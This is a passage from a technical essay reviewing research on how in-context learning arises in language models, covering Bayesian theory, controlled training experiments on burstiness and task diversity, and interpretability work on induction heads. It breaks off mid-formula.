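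This was a written prediction, made a year before GPT-3, that meta-learning could arise unplanned. But the prediction is very weak, because even a stream that repeats a single digit forever meets the conditions, and that stream contains nothing to adapt to. Nobody could have used the argument to find out which abilities a particular body of data would produce.

### From coins to text

In 2021, Xie and colleagues modelled pre-training text as coming from a mixture of hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves between unseen states with fixed probabilities and emits tokens as it goes. Each one in the mixture represents a latent concept, which is a kind of text, such as biography. A prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German / Mahatma Gandhi was Indian / Marie Curie was" then resembles several pieces of biography in a row, so a good predictor infers the concept and continues with a nationality.

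The prompt differs somewhat from the training text, because real biographies don't jump from one person to the next after four words. Xie and colleagues proved that a predictor can still identify the concept despite these improbable jumps. Hahn and Goyal (2023) write in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* that applying this result to real prompts also depends on assuming that similar passages about different people tend to appear next to each other in the training text. The set of concepts is also fixed, so the model can only recognise one of the concepts that made up the corpus.

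Hahn and Goyal allowed for an open-ended set of tasks by assuming that text is compositional. In their model, a grammar builds documents from reusable operations, such as going from a country to its capital, and can apply the same operation to one object after another. Suppose a prompt lists France and Paris, Japan and Tokyo, Kenya and Nairobi. The words may have come together at random, or a process may have repeated one operation on different countries. If the training text came from such a grammar, the second explanation is far more probable, so an ideal predictor continues the pattern.

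Their main theorem concerns an ideal predictor that answers a question after no examples, after one example, and so on up to n − 1. Its total number of errors, averaged over the choice of examples, is at most of the order of

Rₙ + D

where D measures how many operations the task takes to describe, and Rₙ measures how much harder it is for the grammar to repeat an operation n times than to perform it once. Complex tasks therefore need more examples. If Rₙ grows more slowly than n, errors become rare as examples accumulate. For a simple context-free grammar, in which each part of a sentence expands without regard to the others, Rₙ is infinite, and the theorem guarantees nothing. Natural language does have ways to repeat an operation cheaply, such as lists, or sentences like "Ann ordered tea, and Bob coffee".

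The same approach explains why it helps to have a model write out intermediate steps. If a task combines two operations, a model that states the intermediate result can identify each operation separately instead of having to identify the combination. Researchers had observed this benefit before Hahn and Goyal derived it.

The theorem assumes unlimited training data, unlimited capacity and a grammar that gives every possible string some probability. To see what happens when data and capacity are limited, Hahn and Goyal trained transformers of up to 85 million weights on 500 million tokens of artificial text about 30 objects and ten functions. The largest model could not solve the test tasks when its training text came from a mixture of five hidden Markov models, as in Xie's account. When trained on ready-made prompts, it could only evaluate a function from examples. When trained on compositional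 text, it was almost perfect at the simpler tasks and better than chance on the hardest. Models trained on compositional text could also combine two functions that had never appeared in the same training document.

These results support the idea that the structure of the data matters more than its resemblance to prompts. The text was artificial, though, and much more repetitive than real language.

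### How much is inevitable

The boldest claim comes from Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, who call in-context learning a "mathematically inevitable" consequence of doing well at next-token prediction. Their proof is short. The expected loss on a sequence is the sum of the losses at each position. At position ℓ, no model can do better than

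h(ℓ) = H(Xℓ | X₁ … Xℓ₋₁)

which is the uncertainty that remains about token ℓ for someone who knows the true statistics and has seen all the earlier tokens. A model that minimises the total loss reaches this limit at every position.

Now assume that the data are stationary, so that their statistics do not depend on the position. Then

H(Xℓ₊₁ | X₁ … Xℓ) ≤ H(Xℓ₊₁ | X₂ … Xℓ) = H(Xℓ | X₁ … Xℓ₋₁)

The inequality holds because an extra token of context can't increase the average uncertainty, and the equality holds because the data are stationary. So h(ℓ + 1) ≤ h(ℓ), and a model that minimizes the training loss never does worse, on average, with more context. The proof applies to any architecture.

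The sign is "less than or equal", however, so more context may not reduce the loss. Riechers and colleagues show this with a series of small processes. For a single biased coin, context is useless and there is no in-context learning. For a process whose only rule is that it never produces two 1s in a row, all the benefit comes from the last token. The interesting cases are those in which one document differs statistically from the whole collection, as with the two coins. When the collection contains coins of every bias, the ideal predictor's excess loss after ℓ flips is about 0.72/ℓ bits, so it halves each time the context doubles. This is a power law like the one Kaplan's group had measured, and it follows from the data alone, although Riechers and colleagues point out that nested grammatical structure can produce one too.

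Real data are not quite stationary, as the high loss near the centre of images shows, but this is a minor problem for the proof. A bigger problem is that Riechers and colleagues define in-context learning as the fall in loss with context, so the proof shows that it is inevitable only in this broad, unsurprising sense. To show that models will also learn to pick up tasks from context, one has to add the empirical facts that the web text they train on contains many different tasks and that documents reveal them gradually.

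### Ideal predictors and finite models

Even with that fact added, the results describe a model at the minimum of the loss, and no real language model reaches that minimum. If one token in 10,000 of the training text is a flip of one of the two coins, inferring the coin lowers the loss by at most 0.531 bits per flip, or about 0.00005 bits per token over the whole text. A model could therefore be within 0.00005 bits of the lowest possible loss and lack the ability altogether. Learning spelling, grammar and common facts first would lower its loss far more. The smallest GPT-2 model and the largest GPT-3 model were trained with the same kind of objective on similar text, but they differed enormously in what they could do with examples.

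Ideal-predictor theory also doesn't predict when an ability will appear during training. In Hahn and Goyal's experiments, the loss fell continuously, but many of the tasks became solvable suddenly, and at different times. Riechers and colleagues trained small networks on texts that each used only one name after "Mr.", either Wonka or Dursley. They also saw a sudden improvement partway through training, which other researchers have linked to induction heads, the copying components found in transformers. They leave the course of training before convergence to future work. Researchers have also had to find out by experiment how varied the tasks must be before a network stops memorising them.

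Architecture can matter even where the proof doesn't depend on it. On the collection of many coins, Riechers and colleagues' transformers failed to match the ideal curve at the first few positions, even roughly, until the researchers put a special marker at the start of every sequence. The minimum was the same with or without the marker, but the transformers couldn't reach it until the marker was added.

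### Inputs unlike the training data

The theorems apply to data from the same source as the training data. Riechers and colleagues leave out-of-distribution learning for later work, and Ortega's group lists it among the open problems. Yet the prompts that impressed people most, such as the made-up task of mapping sports to animals, seemed the least like anything on the web.

The two-coin example shows why the gap matters. If the ideal two-coin predictor is given flips of a fair coin, which was never in its training data, its expected loss is 1.000 bit on the first flip and 1.380 bits on the second, and approaches 1.737 bits in the long run. In a long series, heads or tails nearly always gets well ahead by chance, and the predictor then assigns almost all the probability to coin A or coin B. Its expected loss would be lower if it ignored the context. This isn't a failure of training, because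 the predictor has the lowest possible loss on its training distribution.

The outcome is different if the training data includes the fair coin. With three equally likely coins that land heads with probability 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the loss on the fair coin rises slightly, to 1.020 bits on the second flip, and eventually returns to 1 bit. Riechers and colleagues found this rise and recovery in their calculations and in trained transformers. How well a model learns one task in context therefore depends on the other tasks in its training data.

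The two training coins could also have produced any sequence that the fair coin produces, so the objective still determines the ideal predictions. For a sequence that could never occur in the training data, the objective does not determine the predictions, and two models with the same perfect loss may behave completely differently. Hahn and Goyal avoid this problem by assuming that every string has some probability. Under this assumption, a new combination of familiar operations counts as rare text from the usual source. That may well be the right view of many surprising prompts, but it applies only to the extent that the operations are familiar.

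Theorists have recently begun to work out what particular networks do beyond their training data. In *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse a transformer with a single attention layer. Each prompt contains example inputs with their outputs, followed by a final input. The outputs come from a linear function that changes from prompt to prompt, and the inputs come from a fixed set of K vectors at right angles to one another. The best strategy is to find the example whose input matches the final one and copy its output. Gradient descent trains the network to do this.

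Deng and colleagues then replace the inputs with a different set of vectors and keep everything else the same. The network's attention scores depend only on directions present in the training inputs, so if the new vectors are at right angles to all the old ones, the scores are all zero. The network then gives every vector an attention weight of 1/K, which means it averages the outputs in the prompt and does no better than random guessing. It had learned to look up familiar inputs without learning to match inputs in general. It can fail even within the familiar space, when the input it has to match points in the average direction of the training inputs.

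This is one simplified network, and a large transformer with many layers may generalise much better. Deng and colleagues also tested BERT, a larger language model, but they measured how well it classified sentences after further training, so the results have little bearing on learning from a prompt. In one test, a BERT model trained on fiction made more errors on government documents, telephone conversations and magazine articles the further these were from fiction, but showed no clear trend on travel writing. Still, one proven counterexample is enough to show that good in-context learning on the training distribution does not imply good in-context learning elsewhere, which also depends on the architecture and the course of training.

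### What someone could have derived before GPT-3

Most of this theory came after GPT-3. Xie, Hahn and Goyal, and Riechers all knew the result they were deriving, and it is easier to find assumptions that lead to a known result than to predict an unknown one. But the mathematics was available earlier. Shah's point about partially observed problems was standard theory, and so is the inequality behind Riechers and colleagues' proof. By May 2019, Ortega's group had shown that an ideal sequence predictor infers its hidden source, and had warned that this could happen without anyone constructing tasks. Radford's group had already speculated in print that language models would infer tasks.

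So someone who combined these ideas in 2019 could have forecast that if web text contained many tasks, and training got close enough to the lowest possible loss, the model would pick up those tasks from context. Both conditions were large assumptions. Anyone could have checked the first by reading web pages, but theory could not settle the second, which required measurements on models of different sizes. Nobody could have calculated in advance which word puzzles GPT-3 would solve.

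This is a problem for the fourth premise of the argument, that nobody can forecast an unplanned capability from what they know about the training. The objective and the data implied the general form of in-context learning, even though no designer had specified it. The premise is more plausible for forecasts about particular tasks, the size of model required, or inputs unlike the training data.

The fifth premise, that no design exists to explain how the ability works, still holds almost entirely. The Bayesian formula specifies what an ideal model predicts on familiar data, but not how it computes those predictions. Riechers and colleagues trained both a recurrent network and a transformer on the Wonka and Dursley texts, and the two reached nearly the same loss at every position. The recurrent network can't contain induction heads, so it must have predicted the text in some other way.

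## Controlled training experiments: the conditions under which in-context learning appears and fades

Theory alone doesn't settle what a real network learns from limited data, so researchers have trained small networks from scratch on artificial data, where they can change one condition at a time. They can't do this with ordinary text, such as the web pages used to train GPT-3, because too many of its properties vary together.

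### Bursts and rare items

Words come in bursts. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) gives the word "burstiness" as an example, since it occurs several times in that paper and never in most others. Word frequencies are also uneven, with a few common words and many rare ones. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues asked whether such properties produce in-context learning.

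The experiment used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters, each drawn by 20 people. Santoro had tested his memory network on it in 2016. In each training sequence, a 12-layer transformer received eight drawings, each followed by its label, and had to predict the label of a ninth. Each character kept its label throughout training. In explicit meta-training, by contrast, the labels or the characters change from task to task, so the network gains little by memorising them.

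In a *bursty* sequence, the ninth drawing's character also appeared three times among the first eight. Another character appeared three times as well, so that the network couldn't rely on giving the most frequent label. In the remaining sequences, the characters were chosen at random.

This left two ways to get a bursty sequence right. The network could find a matching character in the context and copy its label, or it could memorise every character's label, which Chan and colleagues call in-weights learning. They tested for each separately. To test in-context learning, they showed the network four drawings each of two characters it had never seen, and randomly labelled one character 0 and the other 1, so guessing would score 50%. To test memory, they used familiar characters but left the ninth drawing's character out of the context, so a guess would be right about once in 1,600 times.

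As the share of bursty sequences rose, the network learned new characters from context better and memorised less. With 90% of the sequences bursty, in-context learning improved as the researchers increased the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and again when they added rotated and mirrored copies to reach 12,800. Neither many characters nor frequent bursts was enough alone. Giving each character several possible labels, but only one within a sequence, also helped, much as a word with several meanings usually keeps one of them within a document. The researchers were surprised that using 20 different drawings of a character instead of a single image helped too. Varied drawings are harder to match, but they hampered memorising even more.

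In all these experiments, the network became good at one method at the expense of the other, whereas large language models do both. Uneven frequencies allowed both. In a Zipf distribution, the item of rank x appears with probability proportional to 1/x^α. With α = 0, all 12,800 characters were equally common, and the network learned only from context. With α = 1, the ten most common characters account for about 29% of the draws, and the network memorised those ten while still learning new characters from context. Steeper distributions eliminated in-context learning (with α = 3, three characters make up 97% of the data). Natural languages also have an α of about 1, but Chan and colleagues call the match a coincidence and say the best value may differ in other training set-ups.

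The network did almost as well on new characters as on familiar ones, so it was doing more than recognising characters from training. But the ability was modest. The network learned to find a match and copy its label, and the labels 0 and 1 were already familiar. The loss also covered only the last label in each sequence, unlike in next-token prediction. The experiment shows that language-like statistics can produce in-context learning in a small transformer without constructed tasks, but not that they produced it in GPT-3.

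### How many tasks a network needs

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, gave a transformer tasks in which it had to work out a rule. Each prompt held up to 16 examples of the form

y = w · x + noise

where x is a list of eight numbers and w is a list of eight coefficients that stays the same throughout the prompt. The researchers drew M different lists w before training and used only those. They then tested the network on new ones.

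The researchers could calculate two ideal predictors for comparison. One is a Bayesian predictor like the one for the two coins. It knows only the M training tasks and has the lowest possible training loss. The other is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the coefficients as

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where X holds the example inputs, y the example outputs, σ² is the variance of the noise, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression knows nothing about the M training tasks and is the best method for new ones.

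With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like a predictor limited to those tasks, and it did badly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then trained the network on more examples of the same tasks. With 16,384 tasks or fewer, the extra training made the network more specialised, but with 32,768 or more, it brought the network closer to ridge regression. Past that threshold, the network's predictions on new tasks were close to optimal.

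This complicates the claim that the training objective already implied in-context learning. Even with 32,768 tasks, a predictor limited to those tasks would achieve the lowest training loss, but it is clearly worse than ridge regression on new ones. The transformer generalised because it did not reach that minimum loss. Undertraining doesn't seem to explain this. A smaller network's threshold for generalising was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and it did not change when the researchers trained the network four times as long. They suspect that something in the architecture or the optimisation favours the more general solution. The objective therefore explains why the network uses its context on the training tasks, but not why it also does so on new tasks.

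Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, found a similar progression with images. They turned MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, into many tasks by scrambling the pixels in a different way for each task and shuffling which label went with which digit. The transformer received each image together with the previous image's label, the same delay that Hochreiter's group had used in 2001. Its behaviour depended on the number of training tasks:

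- With few tasks, it memorised them all. It knew the right labels from the first image and did not improve over the sequence.
- With more tasks, it improved over the sequence, but only on tasks from its training set. It was using the examples to identify the task.
- With at least 8,192 tasks, it also improved on new tasks, including ones made from Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothing.

The middle stage is task recognition and the last is task learning. Brown's group could not tell the two apart in GPT-3, but here the same architecture did one or the other depending on how many tasks it had trained on. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) divides the behaviour of small transformers into four phases and traces one transition to a race between processes during training.

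These thresholds vary with the experimental setup. In the regression experiments, the threshold rose from about 16,000 to 65,000 tasks as x went from 8 numbers to 32, and it fell when the researchers penalised large weights. Raventós and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to divide a body of web text into tasks and count them.

A more basic objection to extrapolating from such experiments is that they used explicit meta-training, since every training sequence was a small learning problem. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, regard the in-context learning this produces as fundamentally different from that of language models, partly because it generalises poorly outside the training domain. They cite a network that had learned linear functions and cosines in context but failed on combinations of the two. The objection applies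 only partly to Chan's experiment, because its labels stayed fixed.

### Common and unusual tasks

The spread of tasks matters as well as their number. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) compares light-tailed distributions with heavy-tailed ones, which produce extreme cases much more often. About one task in 1.7 million lies more than five units from the centre under a standard bell curve, compared with about one in 65 under a heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

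Azizian and Hasan separate two sources of error: the model may pick the wrong task from the examples, or it may have learned too little from its finite training set to do well on new tasks and sequences. Heavy tails help the model pick the right task, especially when the test tasks differ from the training tasks, because it has learned to treat unusual tasks as plausible. But they also make it harder to learn from a limited training set, because a small sample represents a heavy tail poorly. If the tails are light enough, the theoretical bound on this second error shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of training tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

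The experiments testing these predictions used numerical sequences, such as a randomly moving quantity that keeps returning to its average, rather than text. The trade-off may still explain why moderate unevenness helped Chan's network and extreme unevenness ruined it.

### The ability can fade

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) ran most of their experiments for up to 50 million steps. They used 1,600 characters and made every sequence bursty, so the model could always answer correctly by copying from the context. In-context learning rose to a peak and then declined, as the model slowly came to rely on memorised labels instead. The training loss kept falling throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the decline.

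Making the network deeper didn't prevent in-context learning from fading, and it peaked lower in an 18-layer network than in a 12-layer one. Having more characters slowed the decline. With 256,000 pairs of drawings and labels in total, 12,800 characters with 20 drawings each gave a higher peak and a gentler decline than 1,600 characters with 160 each. A Zipf distribution with α = 1 delayed both the peak and the decline, but with α = 2 in-context learning never appeared. When the researchers replaced the drawings with token representations from the LLaMA language models, in-context learning faded even sooner.

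Similarly, in the regression experiments, a small network trained on fewer tasks than the threshold first approached ridge regression, then moved away from it as it specialised in its training tasks. For most task counts M in this range, the time before it turned away was roughly proportional to M^0.47, so quadrupling the number of tasks about doubled that time.

Singh and colleagues suspected that memorising and learning from context compete for space inside the network. Wider networks, which have more space, lost less of their in-context learning. When the data allowed only one of the two methods, extra width helped with memorising but not consistently with learning from context, so its benefit when the data allowed both probably came from reduced competition.

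*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) adds that the methods cooperate as well as compete, and describes this with a small mathematical model. In-context learning develops faster, but in the long run training favours a rival method that relies on the weights. When the context included the same drawing the model had to label, instead of another drawing of the same character, the rival method lost this advantage and in-context learning persisted. So variety among the drawings, which helped in-context learning appear in Chan's experiments, also seems to make it less likely to last. Singh and colleagues had seen a hint of this when more drawings per character raised the peak of in-context learning but steepened its decline.

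These experiments do not show that large language models lose in-context learning. Singh and colleagues lacked the resources to test one, and suggest that the many rare words in language may postpone the decline. Their setup also differed from language modelling, because the network could eventually memorise every label it needed during training. A language model keeps encountering documents with new names, tables and abbreviations that it can predict only from the context, so copying may always remain useful.

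### Memory, attention and DNA

To test whether the transformer itself mattered, Chan and colleagues replaced it with recurrent networks, including an LSTM, of the same depth, hidden-layer size and number of weights. They trained these networks on the data that had produced in-context learning in the transformer and searched widely over training settings, but none of the networks did better than chance at in-context learning.

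Yet Hochreiter's LSTM had learned new quadratic functions from examples in 2001, so recurrent networks can learn in context. Kirsch and colleagues offer a likely explanation. They measured the size of each network's state, meaning everything it can carry forward from earlier examples to the current prediction. An LSTM's state is a vector of fixed length, while a transformer's grows with every example because attention has access to all of them. Networks of different types learned about equally well when their states were similar in size, even though their numbers of weights differed greatly. Chan and colleagues had matched the number of weights but not the state size, so their recurrent networks may have failed because they had too little memory.

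*MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024) shows that multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the plainest kind of neural network, also learn in context, though they have neither attention nor recurrence. The paper lists mixed results for other architectures. LSTMs failed on Chan's task but succeeded on the artificial language of Xie's group, and many newer sequence models succeed to varying degrees. Attention evidently makes in-context learning easier to acquire, at least on some tasks, but it isn't necessary.

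In-context learning doesn't require human language either. Breslow and colleagues tested Evo2, a family of models trained mainly to predict the next nucleotide in DNA. They had GPT-5-Codex, a language model for programming, generate 100 rules that turn one string of eight bits into another, for example by reversing it, and checked the rules by hand. They encoded the bits as randomly chosen nucleotides. If A stands for 0 and C for 1, a solved example of the reversal rule is AACACCCC followed by CCCCACAA. They gave the same problems to Qwen3, a family of language models, with digits in place of nucleotides.

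With one example, Evo2 did much worse than a program that always gives the most common output. Accuracy in both the Evo2 and Qwen3 families rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of examples. Evo2 gained more than Qwen3 from extra examples but less from larger models. Evo2 was best at copying and at local changes, while Qwen3 was better at rules that depend on a single bit or on a summary of the whole string.

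Breslow and colleagues conclude that in-context learning can arise from large-scale prediction of any sufficiently patterned data. That is plausible, but they tested finished models and did not vary the training data, so they can't tell which patterns were responsible. DNA is full of repeated stretches, which might encourage in-context learning as bursts of words do in text. If in-context learning also requires a long tail of rare items, those items would have to be longer strings in DNA, because it has only four nucleotides.

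### Built-in assumptions

The first two premises of the argument contrast years of deliberate meta-learning with the success of text prediction. In *Why In-Context Learning Models Are Good Few-Shot Learners?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2025) attribute the difference to too much human design in the usual meta-learners. MAML has to learn by gradient descent. Matching networks have to compare each new case with each example, and prototypical networks have to compare it with the average example of each class. Conditional neural processes have to compress all the examples into one summary. Wu and colleagues prove that a large enough transformer can imitate all of these methods, so its design builds in fewer assumptions about how to learn.

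They then built three families of classification tasks, each suited to one of the last three methods. A transformer trained on a single family nearly matched the specialist for that family. A transformer trained on all three did about as well on each as a specialist trained only on that family, but specialists trained on the mixture did worse.

The researchers tested whether the transformer had simply learned the three methods and picked the right one each time. They gave it a new kind of task, in which a point's label depends on whether it lies within some distance of the origin. None of the three methods can do better than guessing on this task. The transformer still improved with more examples, though it fell short of the best possible performance. On familiar kinds of tasks, however, its accuracy dropped noticeably when the inputs came from a different distribution.

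The comparison supports the claim about assumptions, but not a contrast between planned and unplanned learning. Wu and colleagues trained both the transformer and the competing models on constructed tasks to make them fast learners. The transformer had an advantage because they had left more of its learning method open.

Some built-in structure helps, and having few assumptions isn't enough. Kirsch and colleagues trained several learners on their scrambled MNIST tasks and then showed them 99 labelled images from a new task. The table gives each learner's accuracy on the 100th image. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object.

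| Learner | Built-in structure | MNIST, % | Fashion-MNIST, % | CIFAR-10, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | learning rule | 70.3 | 50.8 | 14.8 |
| MAML | learning rule, with a learned starting point | 53.7 | 48.4 | 17.4 |
| VSML | shared weights | 79.0 | 68.5 | 24.1 |
| LSTM | very little | 25.4 | 28.1 | 12.1 |
| Transformer | very little | 73.7 | 62.2 | 19.4 |

The transformer beat both methods that rely on gradient descent, but VSML, an earlier system, did best. VSML was designed to reuse the same weights throughout the network, so the order of the inputs and labels makes no difference. This suits tasks that differ only in how they scramble pixels and labels. The LSTM had as few built-in assumptions as the transformer and did worst.

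Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive*, found that the benefit of building in structure depended on the model's size. They trained transformers on sequences from about 12,000 related hidden Markov models, for which they could calculate the ideal predictions exactly. Transformers of every size strayed furthest from the ideal early in a sequence, when many sources were still possible. The researchers then split the task between two components. One made several guesses about the source, the other predicted the next token under each guess, and the researchers averaged the results. With five guesses, a model of 1.1 million weights, not counting the component that made the guesses, came about as close to the ideal as an ordinary model of 6.3 million. For the largest model, the split made predictions worse, however many guesses it used.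 Gagnon and colleagues think larger models may need such help less, but they don't rule out engineering problems as the cause.

### Producing the ability on purpose

When Kirsch and colleagues trained a network on very many tasks, the loss hardly moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. The network seemed to need something easy to memorise before it could learn to learn, so they kept the labels in a fixed order in part of each batch. The delay disappeared, and the network went smoothly from memorising to learning. They speculate that language contains many such easy parts, which would make it a good curriculum by accident.

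Singh and colleagues kept in-context learning from fading, for as long as they trained, by adding a penalty on large weights. The network then memorised little or nothing, and too strong a penalty brought the fading back. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer specifically to adapt to new families of regression tasks. This helped a lot when they had 64 tasks from the new family for further training, but hardly at all when they had 1,024. In-context learning is easier to suppress, which a developer can do by training on a few dozen tasks, spreading the items evenly instead of in bursts, or making a handful of items dominate the data.

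"Unplanned" therefore describes how people came across in-context learning in language models, not a fixed property of the ability. Two developers could train the same network on the same bursty data, one hoping only for good predictions and the other having chosen the data to produce in-context learning. The resulting networks would be identical, but the ability would be planned only in the second case.

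This further weakens the fourth premise, about forecasting. What people can forecast changes as they measure more conditions. In 2020 nobody had published a threshold for the number of training tasks. Since 2023, anyone who repeats the regression experiment can expect the 8-layer transformer to fail on new problems after training on 64 tasks and to succeed after training on 32,768. Forecasters still lack such measurements for web text.

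These experiments barely affect the fifth premise, about legibility. Raventós and colleagues showed that their network's predictions came close to those of ridge regression, but that doesn't establish whether the network performs a similar calculation.

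## Looking inside trained models: how far the learned way of learning can be read

An engineered system's rule for learning from examples can fit on one line, like the gradient step in MAML's inner loop, and anyone with the weights and examples can calculate the result. There is no such one-line rule for how a language model learns from its prompt. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how it does this by experimenting on the trained model, for instance by removing parts of it or moving activations from one prompt to another. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

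A learning rule is readable when a person has written it down, but people who plan a fast learner often let training find the rule instead. Hochreiter's planned fast learner, for example, has no written rule. The argument's fifth premise therefore isn't quite right to attribute the lack of a readable rule to the ability being unplanned. Even a readable rule may not explain the model it produces. Gradient descent produced GPT-3, but knowing that rule doesn't explain how GPT-3 works.

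So the useful question is how much of the learned rule researchers have managed to recover.

### Induction heads

Researchers have had the most success with copying. In a transformer, each layer contains several attention heads and an MLP. At every position, a head computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at earlier positions, and the better a key matches, the more of that position's value the head adds to the current activations.

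Take a sequence of made-up tokens, so that nothing memorised can help:

```
position   1     2     3     4
token      vex   lum   tor   vex
```

A model that has learned to copy will predict "lum" next. It needs two heads in different layers.

1. The head in the earlier layer attends, at every position, to the position just before. Position 2 now holds the information that it is "lum" and that "vex" preceded it.
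2. At position 4, the head in the later layer forms a query from "vex". The query matches the key at position 2, because that key now carries the information about the preceding token.
3. The later head copies "lum" from position 2 and so raises its probability as the next token.

The later head is the induction head. It works for any tokens because it compares them with each other instead of looking them up in a stored table. A single-layer transformer can't do this, because positions 2 and 4 have nothing in common until the first head has run.

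Researchers at Anthropic discovered these heads in tiny models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) then proposed that the heads account for most in-context learning in large models too, if one includes "fuzzy" heads that match similar tokens as well as identical ones. The paper measured in-context learning in the wide sense, as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th.

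In almost every model they trained, this difference jumped early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. It rose from less than about 0.2 bits per token to about 0.6 and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. Only the one-layer models never developed the heads or showed the jump. The change was big enough to cause a visible bump in the average loss, whereas learning most single abilities, such as arithmetic, would not show. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel, a model that had passed the jump was better than before at completing "Dursleys" when the name was repeated. It was worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had so far always preceded "Dursley".

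Two things that appear together may have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest one themselves, that models may learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would make other mechanisms possible as well. They therefore changed the architecture so that each key became a blend of its own position and the previous one:

kⱼ ← s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

The model learns s, a number between 0 and 1, during training. Because the blend does the earlier head's job, one layer should be enough to produce the jump. One-layer models with the blend did show it, and deeper models showed it sooner than they had without the blend. The researchers also removed heads from finished models. In small models without MLPs, nearly all the in-context learning came from induction heads. They did not run this test on their full-scale models, and they describe their evidence for those models as correlational.

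The 0.6 bits hardly varied with model size, whereas GPT-3's scores on few-shot prompts rose steeply with size. This measure doesn't seem to capture whatever improved between the small and large GPT-3 models, which is a further reason for doubt about large models.

### Reading one head completely

For a small enough network, researchers can read the mechanism from the weights. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two layers, one head per layer and no MLPs, to give an item's label when the two had appeared together earlier. They then rewrote the weights in terms of tokens and positions. Most of the resulting tables were close to zero, and three diagonals dominated. The first connected each position to the one before it, the second matched the token that the first head had retrieved, and the third sent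 the answer to the output. The tables describe what the network does with any possible input.

Muşat and colleagues simplified the network further and proved that, under some assumptions about the data and the starting weights, training can move it in only 19 independent directions, however large it is. Three of these directions mattered, one for each step of the mechanism. When the researchers froze the other 16, the induction head formed slightly sooner. The training time it took to form grew with the square of the context length, so doubling the context length roughly quadrupled the time.

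That law doesn't hold for every task. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* derives slower growth for a different task, roughly proportional to N / log N for a context of length N, and confirms it in simple networks. The difference probably arises partly because the sequences in that task use only ten symbols, so each one recurs many times, while in Muşat's task only one earlier pair is relevant.

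Even an induction head does something subtler than copying. Suppose "lum" has followed "vex" once. Pure copying would make "lum" certain the next time, which is rash after one observation. The usual statistical remedy is to pretend to have seen every continuation α times already:

P(lum | vex) = (count of "vex lum" + α) / (count of "vex" + αV)

where V is the number of possible tokens. With α = 1 and V = 2, this is the formula for the coin of unknown bias. According to *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026), trained induction circuits behave in this way if every sequence begins with a special marker, and match the ideal predictor. Without the marker, they blend the evidence from longer and shorter stretches of context instead. This may be why Riechers's transformers needed such a marker to match the ideal curve.

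*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all the induction heads left models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights performing at chance on synthetic token sequences. A 3-billion-weight model got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that copying also depends on the MLP next to the strongest induction head. In eight small open models, removing that MLP damaged copying about as much as removing the head, or more. In the smallest model, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head.

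These tests measure repetition. But in the word game that turns "stone" into "tonesu", the answer for "cloud" isn't in the prompt, so the model can't copy it.

### Gradient descent inside the activations

Von Oswald and colleagues and, separately, Akyürek and colleagues (2022) made the bolder proposal that a transformer fits a small model to the examples as it reads them. It may do this by running a standard learning algorithm, such as gradient descent, in its activations while its weights stay fixed. If so, the regression network studied by Raventós's group would resemble ridge regression because it runs a similar algorithm.

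The simplest case shows why this is possible. The examples are pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the task is to predict y for a new x with a linear rule, y = w·x. Start from w = 0. One step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with step size η, gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for the new x is then

η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

A simplified attention head computes the same thing if its query is x, its keys are the xᵢ and its values are the yᵢ. The head has to be linear, meaning that it skips the usual step of turning the matches between query and keys into weights that add up to one. Suppose the prompt pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, the new x is 3 and η is 0.1. The head adds 2 × 1 × 3 and 4 × 2 × 3 to get 30, then multiplies by 0.1 to get 3. One step of gradient descent moves w from 0 to 1, so it also predicts 3. The right answer is 6. A second step would bring the prediction to 4.5, and further layers could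 supply further steps.

So the architecture can carry out gradient descent, and in toy settings, with simplified transformers trained on linear regression, researchers found networks that do something of the kind. How much this says about a language model is another matter. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, offer a result that holds for any transformer block. Let a be the output of the attention layer without the examples, a′ its output with them, and W the first weight matrix of the MLP that comes next. If one changes W by

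ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

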